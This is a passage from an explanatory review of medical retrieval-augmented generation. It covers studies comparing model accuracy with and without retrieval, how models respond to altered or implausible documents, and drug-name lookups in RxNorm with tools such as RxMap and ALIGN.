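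For every ten facts an adequate answer needed, the search supplied about four. The passages GPT-4o cited contained about three of them, and those Llama cited contained about two. The models had to fill in the rest from memory or leave it out. For nearly a third of the questions, none of the 16 retrieved passages was relevant.

The 22% looks worse than it is because the criterion was strict. An accurate passage about ibuprofen's chemistry counts as irrelevant if the answer doesn't need it. A person who reads 16 search results may also use only three or four. The share of facts covered is more worrying. The citation rates may understate how much the models used, since a model can draw on a passage without citing it.

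Retrieval made the finished answers slightly worse. The share of GPT-4o's answers in which every statement was true fell by up to 6 percentage points, and the share of must-have facts covered by Llama's answers fell by about 5. Annotators agreed only moderately on what was factual (0.512 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), although the same person judged all four answers to a question, so any one annotator's strictness applied to all four. The evidence that retrieval failed to help these two models is therefore stronger than the evidence that it harmed them.

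Models more often omitted a must-have fact when the search hadn't found support for it or the answer hadn't cited that support, even if the same model had included the fact when answering from memory. The passages in the prompt apparently made the models less likely to use what they could already recall. Llama's statements were also true about 8 points less often when they cited an irrelevant passage than when they cited a relevant one. That comparison is weaker evidence, because a hard question can produce both a poor search and a poor answer.

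### Ibuprofen and poison ivy

In one answer, GPT-4o stated that 400 mg was the safest single dose of ibuprofen. It cited a real study of ibuprofen at that dose, but this was a pharmacokinetic study, which measures how the body absorbs and clears a drug, and it did not address which dose is safe. A reader who checked only the title would probably have been satisfied.

Looking up ibuprofen in a terminology would not have prevented this error, because GPT-4o had not confused the drug with another. A terminology could even cause the same error, because a model could misread RxNorm's tablet strengths or ATC's assumed daily dose as easily as GPT-4o misread the 400 mg in the study.

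In the other case, the question was whether poison ivy is contagious. The search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama 3.1 8B used some of that material in its answer. Terminologies use coded concepts to prevent this kind of error. Limiting the search to plants or skin conditions might well have excluded those passages, but Kim's team did not test such a restriction.

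Citations made these faults harder to notice in one respect, because a reference suggests that readers can check the claim. Both models cited more irrelevant passages than relevant ones. Some of their references matched no retrieved passage, and the annotators could not confirm that all of these existed. Llama produced substantially more unverifiable references than the other model.

### A better search, tried on nine models

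Kim and colleagues then made a change to address each fault. To improve the search, they had the model answer from memory first, then used its reasoning as the search query in place of the original question. A draft answer that names the likely disease may share more words with the right textbook page than a patient's description of a rash does. To filter the results, they trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on 3,200 of the annotators' judgements to discard unhelpful passages. The answering model then writes its answer from the original question and the remaining passages.

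The study tested nine models on 2,374 multiple-choice questions from five medical benchmarks, this time with 32 passages per question. The table lists the models from weakest to strongest, with accuracy in percent and the change in percentage points.

| Model | From memory | With ordinary RAG | With improved RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.9 | +2.1 | +6.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.0 | +0.7 | +2.6 |
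| gpt-oss-20b | 70.2 | −0.3 | +3.1 |
| MedGemma 27B | 71.4 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.1 | −1.4 | +1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 75.7 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.3 | −0.7 | +1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.2 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5 | −2.6 | −1.0 |

All nine models scored higher with improved RAG than with ordinary RAG, but only seven scored higher with improved RAG than from memory alone. GPT-5.4's drop with ordinary RAG is statistically clear, but its 1.0-point drop with the improved version could be chance, as could GPT-4o's half-point gain.

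The pattern was similar on 1,278 published cases from the JAMA journals, where models had to give a diagnosis or the next step in care. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy went from 55.1% without retrieval to 54.8% with ordinary RAG and 60.1% with the improved version. GPT-4o's went from 73.2% to 71.0% and 75.1%, and GPT-5.4's from 85.4% to 80.4% and 84.4%.

Retrieval helped much more on 2,019 dermatology records from a Connecticut health system, where the model had to propose diagnoses without answer options. Llama 3.1 8B's first suggestion matched a documented diagnosis 8.2 points more often with ordinary RAG and 10.5 points more often with the improved version. Perhaps multiple-choice tests understate the benefit of retrieval, because the options already narrow what the model has to consider. Privacy rules kept the GPT models out of this test, so it doesn't show whether a stronger model would also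 have improved. Doctors who reviewed 40 of the records found that Llama missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in six of them under all three approaches.

Neither fix fully solved the problem. Experts who checked 27 of the JAMA cases still judged 36.3% of the passages that Llama cited with the improved system to be irrelevant. The rewritten query can also misdirect the search. In one child's case, the model's first reasoning favoured parvovirus B19, so the search looked for evidence about parvovirus and found nothing on ehrlichiosis, the tick-borne infection the child had.

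### Why stronger models gain less

Kim and colleagues suggest that strong models have already learned most of what is in textbooks and PubMed, so a retrieved passage adds little, and an irrelevant one can still mislead them. They checked whether the models had memorised the public test questions, and removing the few suspicious ones made little difference.

Much of the same pattern follows from how many answers each model gets wrong without retrieval. If retrieval corrected a fifth of any model's wrong answers and spoiled one in twenty of its right ones, Llama 3.1 8B, with 46.1% of its answers wrong, would gain 9.2 points and lose 2.7, for a net gain of 6.5. GPT-5.4, with only 17.5% wrong, would gain 3.5 and lose 4.1, for a net loss of 0.6. These rates are illustrative and were fitted by eye to the improved system's results, but the net changes they give are close to the real ones of +6.6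 and −1.0. At these rates, retrieval lowers the accuracy of any model that already scores above 80%, even if the strongest models use the passages as well as weak ones do.

Retrieval probably also corrects a smaller share of a stronger model's errors, because the questions that model still gets wrong tend to be ones that common references don't answer. Joy and Su's graph of gene facts, for example, corrected a smaller share of GPT-4o's errors than of GPT-4o mini's.

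GPT-5.4 was the strongest of the nine models, and the best models of late 2026 are well ahead of it. Ordinary textbook retrieval would presumably help those models even less on exam questions. But a model can do well on exams and still be weak on drug details. From memory, GPT-5.2 got most drug-label questions and most SNOMED CT codes wrong. On questions like these, a lookup can correct many errors, and there are few right answers it could change to wrong ones.

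Kim and colleagues note that their own benchmarks rarely include the information that most justifies retrieval in medicine, such as recently changed guidelines, a hospital's own protocols and a patient's records. The names and codes of new drugs also belong on that list.

### A positive average

Published trials of medical RAG look more encouraging when pooled. A systematic review and meta-analysis by Liu, McCoy and Wright (Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association, 2025) combined 20 studies that compared a language model with and without retrieval. The pooled odds ratio was 1.35 (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.53). At that ratio, a model that is right 70% of the time without retrieval would be right about 76% of the time with it (odds of 2.33 rising to 3.15).

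The average accuracies that Kim's team reported can be converted roughly to odds ratios, the scale of the pooled figure. On the exam questions, ordinary RAG has an odds ratio of about 1.09 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.84 for GPT-5.4. Improved RAG reaches 1.31 for Llama, close to the pooled figure, and 0.93 for GPT-5.4. The two sets of results are therefore compatible if most of the pooled studies were more like Llama with a good search than GPT-5.4 with a poor one.

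The review may have overstated how much retrieval helps current models, because it covered work from 2023 and 2024, when researchers had only older models to test. A separate review, *Retrieval augmented generation for large language models in healthcare* (Amugongo, Mascheroni and colleagues, 2025), found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were used most often. Both leave far more errors for a good source to correct than current models do.

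Many of the systems also searched a small collection that experts had picked for the questions. One of the pooled studies tested Almanac, which draws on medical guidelines and treatment recommendations. According to *Integrating Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Large Language Models in Nephrology*, a 2024 review, Almanac beat ChatGPT by 18% on average across specialties in 130 clinical scenarios, and scored 91% against 69% in cardiology. A collection of guidelines excludes unrelated material such as passages about comic-book characters, whereas in Kim's collection the right passage had to outrank tens of millions of others.

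A well-chosen source doesn't guarantee that retrieval will improve accuracy. *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Large Language Models for Infective Endocarditis Prophylaxis* tested ten models on a single 2021 guideline about giving antibiotics to prevent a heart infection. The researchers had predicted that retrieval would raise accuracy, but the effect was not statistically significant and results varied widely across models.

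The pooled average may also be too high. The Almanac study compared the system with ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Bard rather than with Almanac without retrieval, so some of the difference may come from the underlying models or their instructions. Bing Chat also searched the web, so it is a poor stand-in for a model without retrieval. In addition, teams usually evaluate their own systems, and a system that failed to beat plain ChatGPT was less likely to become a paper. These problems don't show that retrieval has no average benefit, but they do mean that the interval from 1.19 to 1.53, which measures only statistical uncertainty about the average, is too narrow as a guide to how the next system will perform.

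The studies also measured different things. Amugongo and colleagues found no standard way of evaluating these systems, and many scores count only whether the final answer was right. The same nephrology review describes LiVersa, a liver-disease system built on 30 specialist guidelines. It answered all ten test questions correctly, but its explanations for three were not entirely accurate. Scoring only the final answers would give it full marks, but Kim's annotators, who judged every statement separately, would have recorded the errors.

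### From passages to drug records

The reviews mostly cover systems that search text. Of the 67 studies in *Improving Large Language Model Applications in the Medical and Nursing Domains* (Miao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), 36 retrieved text and 17 used knowledge graphs, which are closer to a terminology because they attach each fact to a named thing. Nobody has yet followed a drug lookup from query to finished answer as Kim's team did for passages, so what follows is inference from the stages that team measured.

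An exact-match lookup should remove most of the problems in the first stage because it returns one entry or nothing. In Kim's study, the search failed for nearly a third of the questions but still returned 16 passages for each. A ranked search, like the one Born and colleagues tested with five candidate concepts, doesn't have this advantage.

The parvovirus case suggests that it is probably safer for the program to look up a drug name exactly as the user typed it, and to show the user any correction, than to let the model interpret the name. Rewriting questions with the model's own reasoning helped on average because many medical questions lack the words a good search needs. But a question about a drug usually contains the drug's name, and if the model changes that name, the lookup may return a record for a different medicine. No study here compares the two approaches.

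A terminology would do badly on Kim's measure of coverage because it contains no dosing advice, warnings or evidence of benefit. Even a perfect match to the right entry could give the model as little useful information as a failed search, and the official code could make the answer look better supported than it is.

The model must also use what it receives. GPT-4o cited about half of the relevant passages it was given, and Llama little more than a quarter. One short record is harder to overlook than one passage among 16, and when Ahn and colleagues let models search a catalogue of medical concepts, the models almost always copied the catalogue's numbers. But copying a number is easier than correcting an explanation to match a record. A model that has wrongly learned that antazoline narrows blood vessels could cite its antiallergic code, R01AC04, and still describe it as a decongestant. How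 often models do this with drug records is unknown.

For the strongest models, what matters most is how often lookups turn right answers into wrong ones. If a model classifies common drugs correctly 95% of the time, a lookup that corrects half of its errors adds 2.5 points, but spoiling about one right answer in 38 cancels that gain. That rate is plausible for misspelled names, foreign brands and combination products whose code covers only one ingredient. Models can hardly recall RxCUIs at all, so the same lookup could spoil every right answer there and still greatly improve accuracy.

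Kim and colleagues advise developers to compare each system with the same model without retrieval, under matched settings, and to repeat the comparison whenever the model, the search program or the collection changes. For a drug terminology, the comparison would also need to count wrong matches separately from wrong answers that follow a correct match. A better matching program can reduce wrong matches, but fixing a wrong answer after a correct match requires a source that contains the needed fact or a model that uses it better.

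## When the record is missing or contradicts the model

A lookup can correct a guess made from a drug's name only if the model follows a correct record that contradicts the guess. If the search finds nothing, the model has to report that instead of relying on the name. It also can't safely follow every record, because some are wrong or belong to another drug.

### A dose of 30 mg, 45 mg or 300 mg

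*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) measured both faults, ignoring a correct document and following a false one, in six models of that year. The researchers had GPT-4o write 1,294 questions on six subjects, each paired with a document that contained the answer. For the 249 questions about drug doses, the documents were pages from UpToDate, a reference work for clinicians. The researchers also made altered copies of these pages, with doses ranging from one tenth to ten times the true dose. Each model answered first without a document, then with a true or altered copy in the prompt.

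One question was about the maximum daily dose of the antipsychotic olanzapine for agitation in adults with psychiatric disorders. Without a reference page, GPT-4o answered 20 mg; the correct answer was 30 mg. It switched to 30 mg when given the unaltered page, and to 45 mg when the dose on the page was changed to 45 mg. It kept its answer of 20 mg when the dose was changed to 3, 12 or 300 mg. The model rejected three of the four false doses, but it had no basis for distinguishing the correct 30 mg from the altered 45 mg.

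The first two columns of figures below cover all six subjects, and the last two cover drug doses only.

| Model | Kept its own wrong answer when the document was right | Adopted the document's wrong answer when its own was right | Doses right, alone | Doses right, with the true page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 4.2% | 31.3% | 56.6% | 82.7% |
| Claude Sonnet | 5.1% | 40.1% | 53.4% | 77.5% |
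| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.4% | 49.0% | 21.3% | 73.5% |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 60.8% | 57.8% | 86.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.7% | 62.6% | 44.6% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3 | 4.1% | 52.9% | 31.7% | 59.8% |

Following a false document was by far the more common fault. But even with the true document, the models got between 14% and 40% of dose questions wrong, compared with at most 8% of questions about people's names. A drug page lists different doses for different conditions and formulations, so a model may well copy a real number from the wrong line. Adding four more documents to the prompt lowered GPT-4o's score on doses from 86.3% to 81.9%.

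Models were more likely to follow the document when they had given their own answer a low probability. That is sensible only if the probabilities reflect how likely the answers are to be correct, and for doses they didn't. Llama 3 gave its own dose answers an average probability of 0.79 but got fewer than a third right.

Wu and colleagues tried a correction that takes the model's answers with and without the document, ranks the probability of each against its usual range in that condition, and keeps the higher-ranked answer. On the table's scale, it cut GPT-4o's rate of following false documents from 60.8% to about 21%, but raised its rate of ignoring true ones from 4.1% to about 17%. If q is the share of conflicts in which the document is wrong and the model right, the correction removes about 0.39q errors per conflict and adds about 0.13(1 − q), so it reduces errors overall only when q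 is above about a quarter.

When a model and an official list disagree about a drug code, the list is wrong far less often than that, because models hardly ever recall the codes, so a system should follow the list. This doesn't apply to dose text that a search program has pulled from an unknown website. All six models are now old, and the rates are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026, but the trade-off between the two faults doesn't depend on a model's age.

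### Facts supplied and facts recalled

A model that accepts a contradicting fact must also work out what follows from it. Mohan and Karaletsos (2025) tested this in *How Well Do LLMs Understand Drug Mechanisms?*, using DrugMechDB, the set of curated pathways that Joy and Su also used. Each pathway is a chain of links from a drug, through proteins and processes, to a disease. The researchers wrote 6,000 questions in which they added, deleted or reversed one link and presented the change as an observation in patients taking an experimental drug. Half were controls, where the change involved, for example, a protein with no role in the pathway.

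The prompt always included the change. In one setting it also included the drug's normal mechanism, and in the other the model had to recall that mechanism. The last two columns cover questions that reversed a link in the middle of the chain, which were one of the hardest groups.

| Model | All questions: mechanism recalled | All questions: mechanism supplied | Reversed middle link: recalled | Reversed middle link: supplied |
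|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60% | 86% | 10.1% | 72.2% |
| o3-mini | 63% | 92% | 16.7% | 60.5% |
| o3 | 71% | 95% | 32.6% | 87.6% |
| o4-mini | 76% | 97% | 30.6% | 88.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 77% | 94% | 56.4% | 83.6% |

Qwen3-4B has only about four billion weights, but with the mechanism supplied it nearly matched the best of the OpenAI models.

One question involved ceftriaxone, an antibiotic that works by blocking PBP2, a protein bacteria need to build their cell walls. The prompt stated that the drug increased PBP2's activity in these patients. The drug should then fail or do harm, but o4-mini reasoned that a higher dose might achieve the usual blocking and concluded that the drug's action was only partly blocked. The model's reasoning included the new fact but explained it away to preserve its original conclusion.

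The recall figures for the reversed links are too low, because the "partly blocked" option was sometimes justified. DrugMechDB doesn't list every route by which a drug works, and in one case the researchers confirmed a second route by searching the web. Counting that option as correct raises GPT-4o's recall from 10.1% to 54.9% and o3's from 32.6% to 85.3%. Mohan and Karaletsos say the true figures lie between the strict and the relaxed ones.

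The test also can't detect a model that follows the prompt too readily, since the changes in the prompt are always supposed to be treated as true. It does suggest that a bare contradicting fact, such as antazoline's antiallergic ATC code, is a weak correction. A passage that describes the mechanism should help more.

### Trials of bowling balls and heroin

The opposite fault is still present in newer models. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, a group that overlaps with the drug-name study, took 203 questions from Cochrane reviews, each asking whether a treatment does better or worse than an alternative. Every question came with the randomised trials that the reviewers had used, about two on average. GPT-5-mini then replaced the treatment, in the question and throughout the trials, with one of four kinds of substitute:

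- a made-up word, such as "blirbex"
- a real treatment, normally for some other condition
- an everyday object, such as a bowling ball
- a poison or illegal drug, such as mustard gas or heroin

The researchers dropped three items that GPT-5-mini refused to write, which left 809. Nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, could answer that the outcome was higher, lower, no different or uncertain.

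Without the trials, the models chose "uncertain" more often for the substitutes than for the real treatments, so they partly detected that heroin was out of place. With the trials in the prompt, they lost most of that caution and largely gave the answer the original trials supported. Even when the prompt told the models to be sceptical, each one's share of "uncertain" answers averaged less than 13 percentage points higher for the substitutes than for the real treatments. Neither size nor medical training made a model clearly more cautious.

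The models did no better at noticing implausible treatments in their written reasoning. One model suggested that "SIM card" might be a flat, absorbable material, and another calculated results for the "ladder" arm of an HIV trial without comment. In up to 80% of outputs about poisons, the models expressed no hesitation. There were exceptions, such as a model that questioned a trial's reliability because cocaine is not an HIV treatment.

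The researchers tried two remedies on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. In one, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged implausible evidence, and the model received the warning. In the other, the model first answered from memory and then saw that answer beside the trials. Both remedies made the models slightly more doubtful but mostly failed. The second failure matters for drug lookups, at least with models of this size, because comparing the record with the model's own memory is an obvious safeguard there too.

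One can fairly object to calling all this a fault, since the prompt asked for an answer based on the articles, and "higher" correctly reflects what they reported. Mo and colleagues acknowledge that following the supplied text is usually desirable and don't claim to know where the limit should lie. The made-up words show why that limit is hard to set. To a model, "blirbex" looks just like the name of a drug that regulators approved after its training ended, and a model that rejected trials of blirbex would also reject trials of the new drug. The text alone can't show whether the drug is real, so the system needs information about where the text came from.

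*ClashEval* found that models resist absurd values, yet in the later study they accepted bowling balls as treatments. The amount of altered text probably explains the difference. In *ClashEval*, one altered figure contradicted one remembered figure. In the later study, whole trials repeated the substitute many times, and the question was worded as if it were a real treatment. A case study of Qwen2.5-7B supports this explanation. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations to tell treatments from everyday objects. It classed "toaster" as a treatment after about six mentions in the altered trials, but not after as many mentions scattered through unrelated trial text.

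A drug database is unlikely to list heroin as a treatment for hypertension. A lookup is more likely to return an accurate record of a similar drug, such as naphazoline's entry for antazoline. Nothing in that entry would look absurd, so neither kind of resistance would help.

### Looking up dimicillin

Dimicillin, a fictional penicillin from Mo and colleagues, shows how a lookup can go wrong when the record is missing. The steps below are inferred from the National Library of Medicine's documentation, and the live service may respond differently.

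No medicine is named dimicillin, so according to the National Library of Medicine an exact search should return an empty element in place of the RxCUI. The reply would contain no error message or statement that the drug doesn't exist. The normalized search should also return nothing, because none of its steps turns dimicillin into the name of a real drug.

A developer who sees many empty replies will be tempted to add the approximate search, which can match an unknown name to the wrong drug. According to an older National Library of Medicine description of the algorithm, the program replaced an unknown word of five or more letters with the drug name closest to it in spelling. In one of its examples, three edits turn "abuticep" into abatacept, an arthritis drug. Ampicillin and penicillin are each three edits from dimicillin, so the program would probably have returned products containing one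 or both. A model could then have written that dimicillin is a penicillin antibiotic and cited a genuine RxCUI.

That answer repeats the inference a model makes without a lookup. Dimicillin ends in "-icillin", like ampicillin and penicillin, so a search based on spelling favours its supposed class for the same reason the model does. Their agreement wouldn't be independent evidence, and the citation would make the false claim look checked.

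RxNorm's approximate search used to report a spelling correction in a comment, such as "Spelling substitution: aspirin for aspirn". The National Library of Medicine's *API Changes 202107* (2021) announced a new search engine with a different score and no comment field. According to the library's *getApproximateMatch* page, the field for the original search term is now always empty, and some results omit the drug's name unless the program has a licence. In the page's example, a search for "zocor 10 mg", two different RxCUIs tie for first place and one has no name. Scores are comparable only within one set of results, so no fixed cutoff separates good matches from bad ones. A program therefore has to keep the user's spelling, fetch the name of the match, and compare the two.

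The National Library of Medicine's *getSpellingSuggestions* function has a similar limit because it suggests only terms in RxNorm. It returns "ambien" for "ambienn", but for a fake name it can return either a real drug or an empty list.

The approximate search was designed to assist human experts and was never meant to work unsupervised. In *An Approximate Matching Method for Clinical Drug Names*, Peters, Kapusnik-Uner and colleagues (2011) tested it on 17,164 drug names, taken from prescriptions and a commercial drug list, that the exact and normalized searches had failed to match. The right concept was among the top three candidates in 90–96% of the cases where the program found it at all. Spelling correction was the weakest part and helped in 42 of 480 uses across the three test sets. Many of the unknown words weren't drug names ("capsul" became "capsin"), and an unfamiliar brand often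 turned into a different brand. The test names also belonged to actual products, whereas any correction of an invented drug's name would be wrong.

### Real drugs that return nothing

An empty reply from RxNorm does not prove that a drug is fake. RxNorm's list is mainly American, so it can miss real drugs used elsewhere. It can also miss a drug still in trials, even if WHO has already given it an INN.

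A record may also be missing because of timing. According to NLM, the weekly files between RxNorm's monthly releases add only selected new data. Copies of RxNorm can lag further. In *Lag time on RxNorm updates?*, a thread on the forum of the group that maintains the OMOP vocabularies, a user asked about margetuximab, a breast cancer antibody that the FDA approved on December 16, 2020. The drug already had an RxCUI, but the user couldn't find its RxNorm entry in Athena, the catalogue that Ahn and colleagues later let their models search. Athena's copy of RxNorm dated from January 4, 2021.

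Athena returned an empty reply for margetuximab, an approved cancer drug. A model that took this as proof that the drug doesn't exist would have been wrong, but it could have correctly inferred from the -mab in the name that margetuximab is an antibody. Relying on the name gives the wrong result for dimicillin, though, and Athena's reply is empty for that name too.

How much an empty reply means depends on how common invented drug names are. Suppose, for illustration, that one question in 1,000 is about an invented drug, and that 2% of real names return nothing because the drug is new or foreign or the name is misspelled. Of 100,000 questions, 100 about invented drugs would return nothing, but so would 1,998 about real ones. Fewer than 5% of the empty replies would then come from invented drugs. In an experiment where half the names are invented, 98% would. Treating an empty reply as a sign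 of an invented drug could therefore work well in the experiment but mislead most people who get an empty reply in practice.

When a search finds no match, the safest reply is only that the release of RxNorm searched has no entry under that spelling, and that RxNorm covers mainly US drugs. The program can also ask whether the user meant a similar name. Checking a second list, such as WHO's INNs, can catch many of the new and foreign drugs that RxNorm lacks.

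It is unclear whether models would stop when a drug database returns an empty reply. Most models declined to answer drug-label questions when the label didn't contain the answer, but in the test with Brazilian primary-care codes they often chose a code when they should have left the answer blank. Neither test included an empty database reply.

### A test with lookup on and off

None of the studies described here compares how much a model relies on class stems with and without a lookup. Mo and colleagues tested models without any outside source in their drug-name study, but their design would be easy to extend. The experimenter would ask the same questions about the same four versions of each name with no lookup, with exact lookup, and with approximate lookup.

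In the earlier worked example, the probabilities were 0.9 for the real name, 0.7 when only the class stem was real, 0.2 when only the distinctive part was real and 0.1 when neither was, giving a class-stem score of 0.75. Suppose approximate lookup returns real penicillins for dimicillin, and the four probabilities become 0.95, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.05. The class-stem score rises to 0.85/0.90, or 0.94, so the lookup has made the model more dependent on the ending. With exact lookup, a model that accepts empty replies might give 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, which would lower the score to zero.

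That zero would be partly automatic, because rejecting every name without a record is enough to produce it. The more demanding test needs real drugs whose endings mislead, such as antazoline and nystatin. For each drug, the model would answer under four conditions:

| What the prompt contains | What it tests |
|---|---|
| No record | Whether the name misleads the model in the first place |
| The drug's own record | Whether the model gives up a wrong inference |
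| The record of a similarly named drug, presented as the right one | Whether the model obeys a false record |
| An unrelated record of the same length | Whether extra text alone changes the answer |

A fifth group should contain real drugs too new for the list, to measure how often a model denies that a drug exists because the lookup returned nothing. Graders would separately score whether the model correctly judged if the drug exists, whether it looked up the right drug, and whether its statements about the drug were true.

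If antazoline's own record corrects the answer about as often as naphazoline's record makes it wrong, the model is mostly copying, and the system's reliability will depend on how well it matches names. If neither record has much effect on the answer, better matching won't help, and the fix has to come from training.

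## Systems run on real medication records

Most of the tests described so far began with a clean drug name or a well-formed question, but hospital records, household surveys and drug-safety reports are messier. A pharmacy entry may read POTASS. CL 10MEQ @@ or PPA/PYRIL/P-TLOX/PHENIR, and a program has to identify the ingredients before it can look anything up. RxNorm's approximate search often fails on such strings. A language model reads abbreviations fairly well but makes up identifiers. Several teams have therefore used a model to read the text and a terminology to supply the codes.

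### LOESTRIN FE 1/20, step by step

*RxMap* (Korpela, Rubin and colleagues, 2026) describes a free web tool from Johns Hopkins University that turns a medication string into RxNorm ingredient codes. The program first removes anything in parentheses, tidies the spacing and puts the text in capitals. RxNorm's approximate search then returns its best candidate, and the program follows RxNorm's links from that entry to its generic ingredient or combination. A language model also reads the original string and lists the generic ingredients. Its prompt includes the search result, with an instruction to trust the original string where the two conflict.

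A rule compares the two ingredient lists and labels the result:

| Label | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | The lists are identical | "Ibuprofen" in both |
| Moderate | The lists match once the program has converted every name to RxNorm's standard form | "Acetylsalicylic acid, codeine" and "aspirin, codeine phosphate" |
| Low | The lists still differ, so the program works from the model's list alone | A pack with an ingredient that the search missed |

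Korpela and colleagues tested strings including "LOESTRIN FE 1/20", the name of a contraceptive pack whose hormone tablets contain 1 mg of norethindrone acetate and 20 micrograms of ethinyl estradiol, with iron tablets for the remaining days. The string names no ingredient, and its only indication of the iron is "FE". The correct output is RxCUI 384410 for the combination of ethinyl estradiol and norethindrone, and RxCUI 24941 for ferrous fumarate, the iron.

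If the search finds only the hormones and the model lists all three ingredients, the lists differ, so the result gets a low-confidence label. The program looks for one RxNorm entry that contains all three, doesn't find one, and tries the pairs. It finds a match for one pair, 384410, and then looks up the remaining ingredient. The model never writes a code, so it cannot invent one, though it can still name a wrong ingredient.

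RxMap assigns ATC codes last, taking them from RxNorm or from a companion service that links drugs to classes. It accepts a code from the companion service only if the linked entry has exactly the same ingredients. If a combination drug has no code of its own, RxMap may give codes for its parts and mark the coverage as partial.

### What the model added

Korpela and colleagues tested the tool on 22,624 distinct strings from a US survey of household medical spending and 1,363 from a group of HIV studies. The table gives F1 scores, first for the exact RxCUI and then for the ingredients, where a partly correct combination gets partial credit.

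| Method | Survey: RxCUI | Survey: ingredients | HIV studies: RxCUI | HIV studies: ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules-only pipeline built for Canadian data | 0.240 | 0.300 | 0.720 | 0.877 |
| RxMap's RxNorm search alone | 0.859 | 0.832 | 0.896 | 0.898 |
| RxMap with GPT-5 nano | 0.906 | 0.919 | 0.919 | 0.925 |
| RxMap with Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.966 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 0.953 |

On the survey's RxCUIs, the combined system closed about three quarters of the gap between the search's score and a perfect score with Gemini 2.0 Flash, and a third of it with GPT-5 nano. The remaining gap was nearly three times as large with GPT-5 nano (0.094 against 0.034), though Korpela and colleagues call the two variants comparable and suggest that the choice of model matters little. Both are small models, well behind the strongest of late 2026.

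The comparison also lacks a condition in which the model lists the ingredients unaided and an exact lookup turns them into codes, so it is unclear how much the approximate search contributes once a model is reading the strings. The search may even do some harm, because the model sees its result before answering. For the same reason, agreement between the model and the search is not independent confirmation, and the high-confidence label deserves a little less trust than its name suggests.

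Korpela and colleagues report that the tool takes about 3.7 seconds and costs about $0.0002 per string with Gemini. That comes to about $4.50 for the whole survey, and 23 hours if strings are processed one at a time. Repeated strings cost nothing extra because the program stores earlier results.

Most of the remaining errors were in the low-confidence group. The system returned vitamin D where the answer key had cholecalciferol, a specific form of it. It mapped herbal supplements to an active compound instead of the plant, and picked the wrong salt for some branded products. Such errors hardly matter when counting how many people take vitamin D, but they could matter in a study that compares its forms.

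The answer key looks wrong for one of the ten survey examples that the paper prints. The key lists DIPHEN-ATROP as diphenhydramine, an antihistamine, plus atropine. The abbreviation far more likely means diphenoxylate with atropine, a common treatment for diarrhoea sold as Lomotil. If so, a system that read the string correctly would lose a point. One doubtful entry can't establish an error rate for the key, but with scores above 0.96, a few percent of wrong entries would account for much of the remaining error.

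### Rules without a model

The weakest method in the table did very well on the data it was built for, Canada's national database of suspected side effects. *Enhancing adverse drug reaction data quality in Canada* (Chalabianloo, Abdullah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The database contains 46,585 distinct drug names, including 149 ways of writing acetylsalicylic acid. The program removes doses and packaging terms, sends what remains to RxNorm's approximate search and accepts the top result without further checks. If the search returns nothing, the program looks for an alternative name in Athena, the OMOP catalogue.

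The program found an RxCUI for 94.5% of the names. Two pharmacists then judged 200 pairs of original and standardised names without knowing what the program had decided. The published rates imply that 99 of the program's 101 matches were right, and that it should have matched 29 of the other 99 pairs.

Precision was 98% in that check but only 24% on Korpela's survey strings. Part of the gap comes from the matching criteria, since the pharmacists only had to decide whether two names meant the same medicine, whereas Korpela and colleagues required the exact RxNorm concept. They also attribute the low figure to the pipeline's trouble with products that have several ingredients. Local tuning probably explains some of the rest. The last revision added hand-written special cases and raised the match rate in Canada from 87.2% to 94.5%, but a list of Canadian exceptions is little help with American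 pharmacy shorthand. Either the list also missed some names in Canada or the paper contains an error, because it gives the French paracetamol brand Doliprane as an example of both a successful match and an unmatched name.

Chalabianloo and colleagues went on to show how correct drug names can help detect side effects. Reports about mesalamine, a bowel drug, were scattered over 15 brand names. The team tested whether asthenia (weakness) was reported more often than expected, using a score that counts as a signal only if its lower bound exceeds zero. The highest lower bound for any single brand was −0.01, while the lower bound for all the brands together was 0.01, barely above the threshold. The team chose this example knowing that the side effect was already established. It shows that merging names can reveal a signal, but not how often that happens.

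### Old clinical trials and the ATC tree

*Unlocking Historical Clinical Trial Data with ALIGN* (Seedat, Tozzi and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier combined design, built at AstraZeneca to add missing codes to 22 old trials in rheumatoid arthritis and lupus. ALIGN collects candidate codes from an embedding search, a keyword search and a model's suggestions. It fetches each candidate's official description, and a model discards the candidates that don't fit. The model then picks from the rest in a multiple-choice question that includes "None of the above".

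The table shows accuracy at ATC's fourth level, the chemical subgroup, so A10BA would be enough for metformin.

| Method | GPT-4o-mini: arthritis | GPT-4o-mini: lupus | GPT-4o: arthritis | GPT-4o: lupus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 50.0% | 48.9% | 71.6% | 74.6% |
| Ordinary retrieval | 65.3% | 66.3% | 69.1% | 69.4% |
| ALIGN | 72.2% | 73.3% | 77.5% | 81.0% |

Ordinary retrieval helped the weaker model by 15 points or more but made the stronger one slightly worse. Kim and colleagues later found the same pattern with medical exam questions. ALIGN beat the models with or without ordinary retrieval, probably because it combined the model's own suggestions with the search results instead of replacing one with the other. It cost $0.0007 per code with GPT-4o-mini and $0.02 with GPT-4o.

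ALIGN coded medical-history terms in MedDRA, a vocabulary of symptoms and diagnoses, but its extra steps did not improve on ordinary retrieval there. Both got 87–90% right at the most detailed level tested, compared with 53–56% for GPT-4o-mini alone. Matching "high blood pressure" to "hypertension" is mostly a question of synonyms, whereas an ATC code also depends on how the drug is given and what it is for, which often can't be determined from the name alone.

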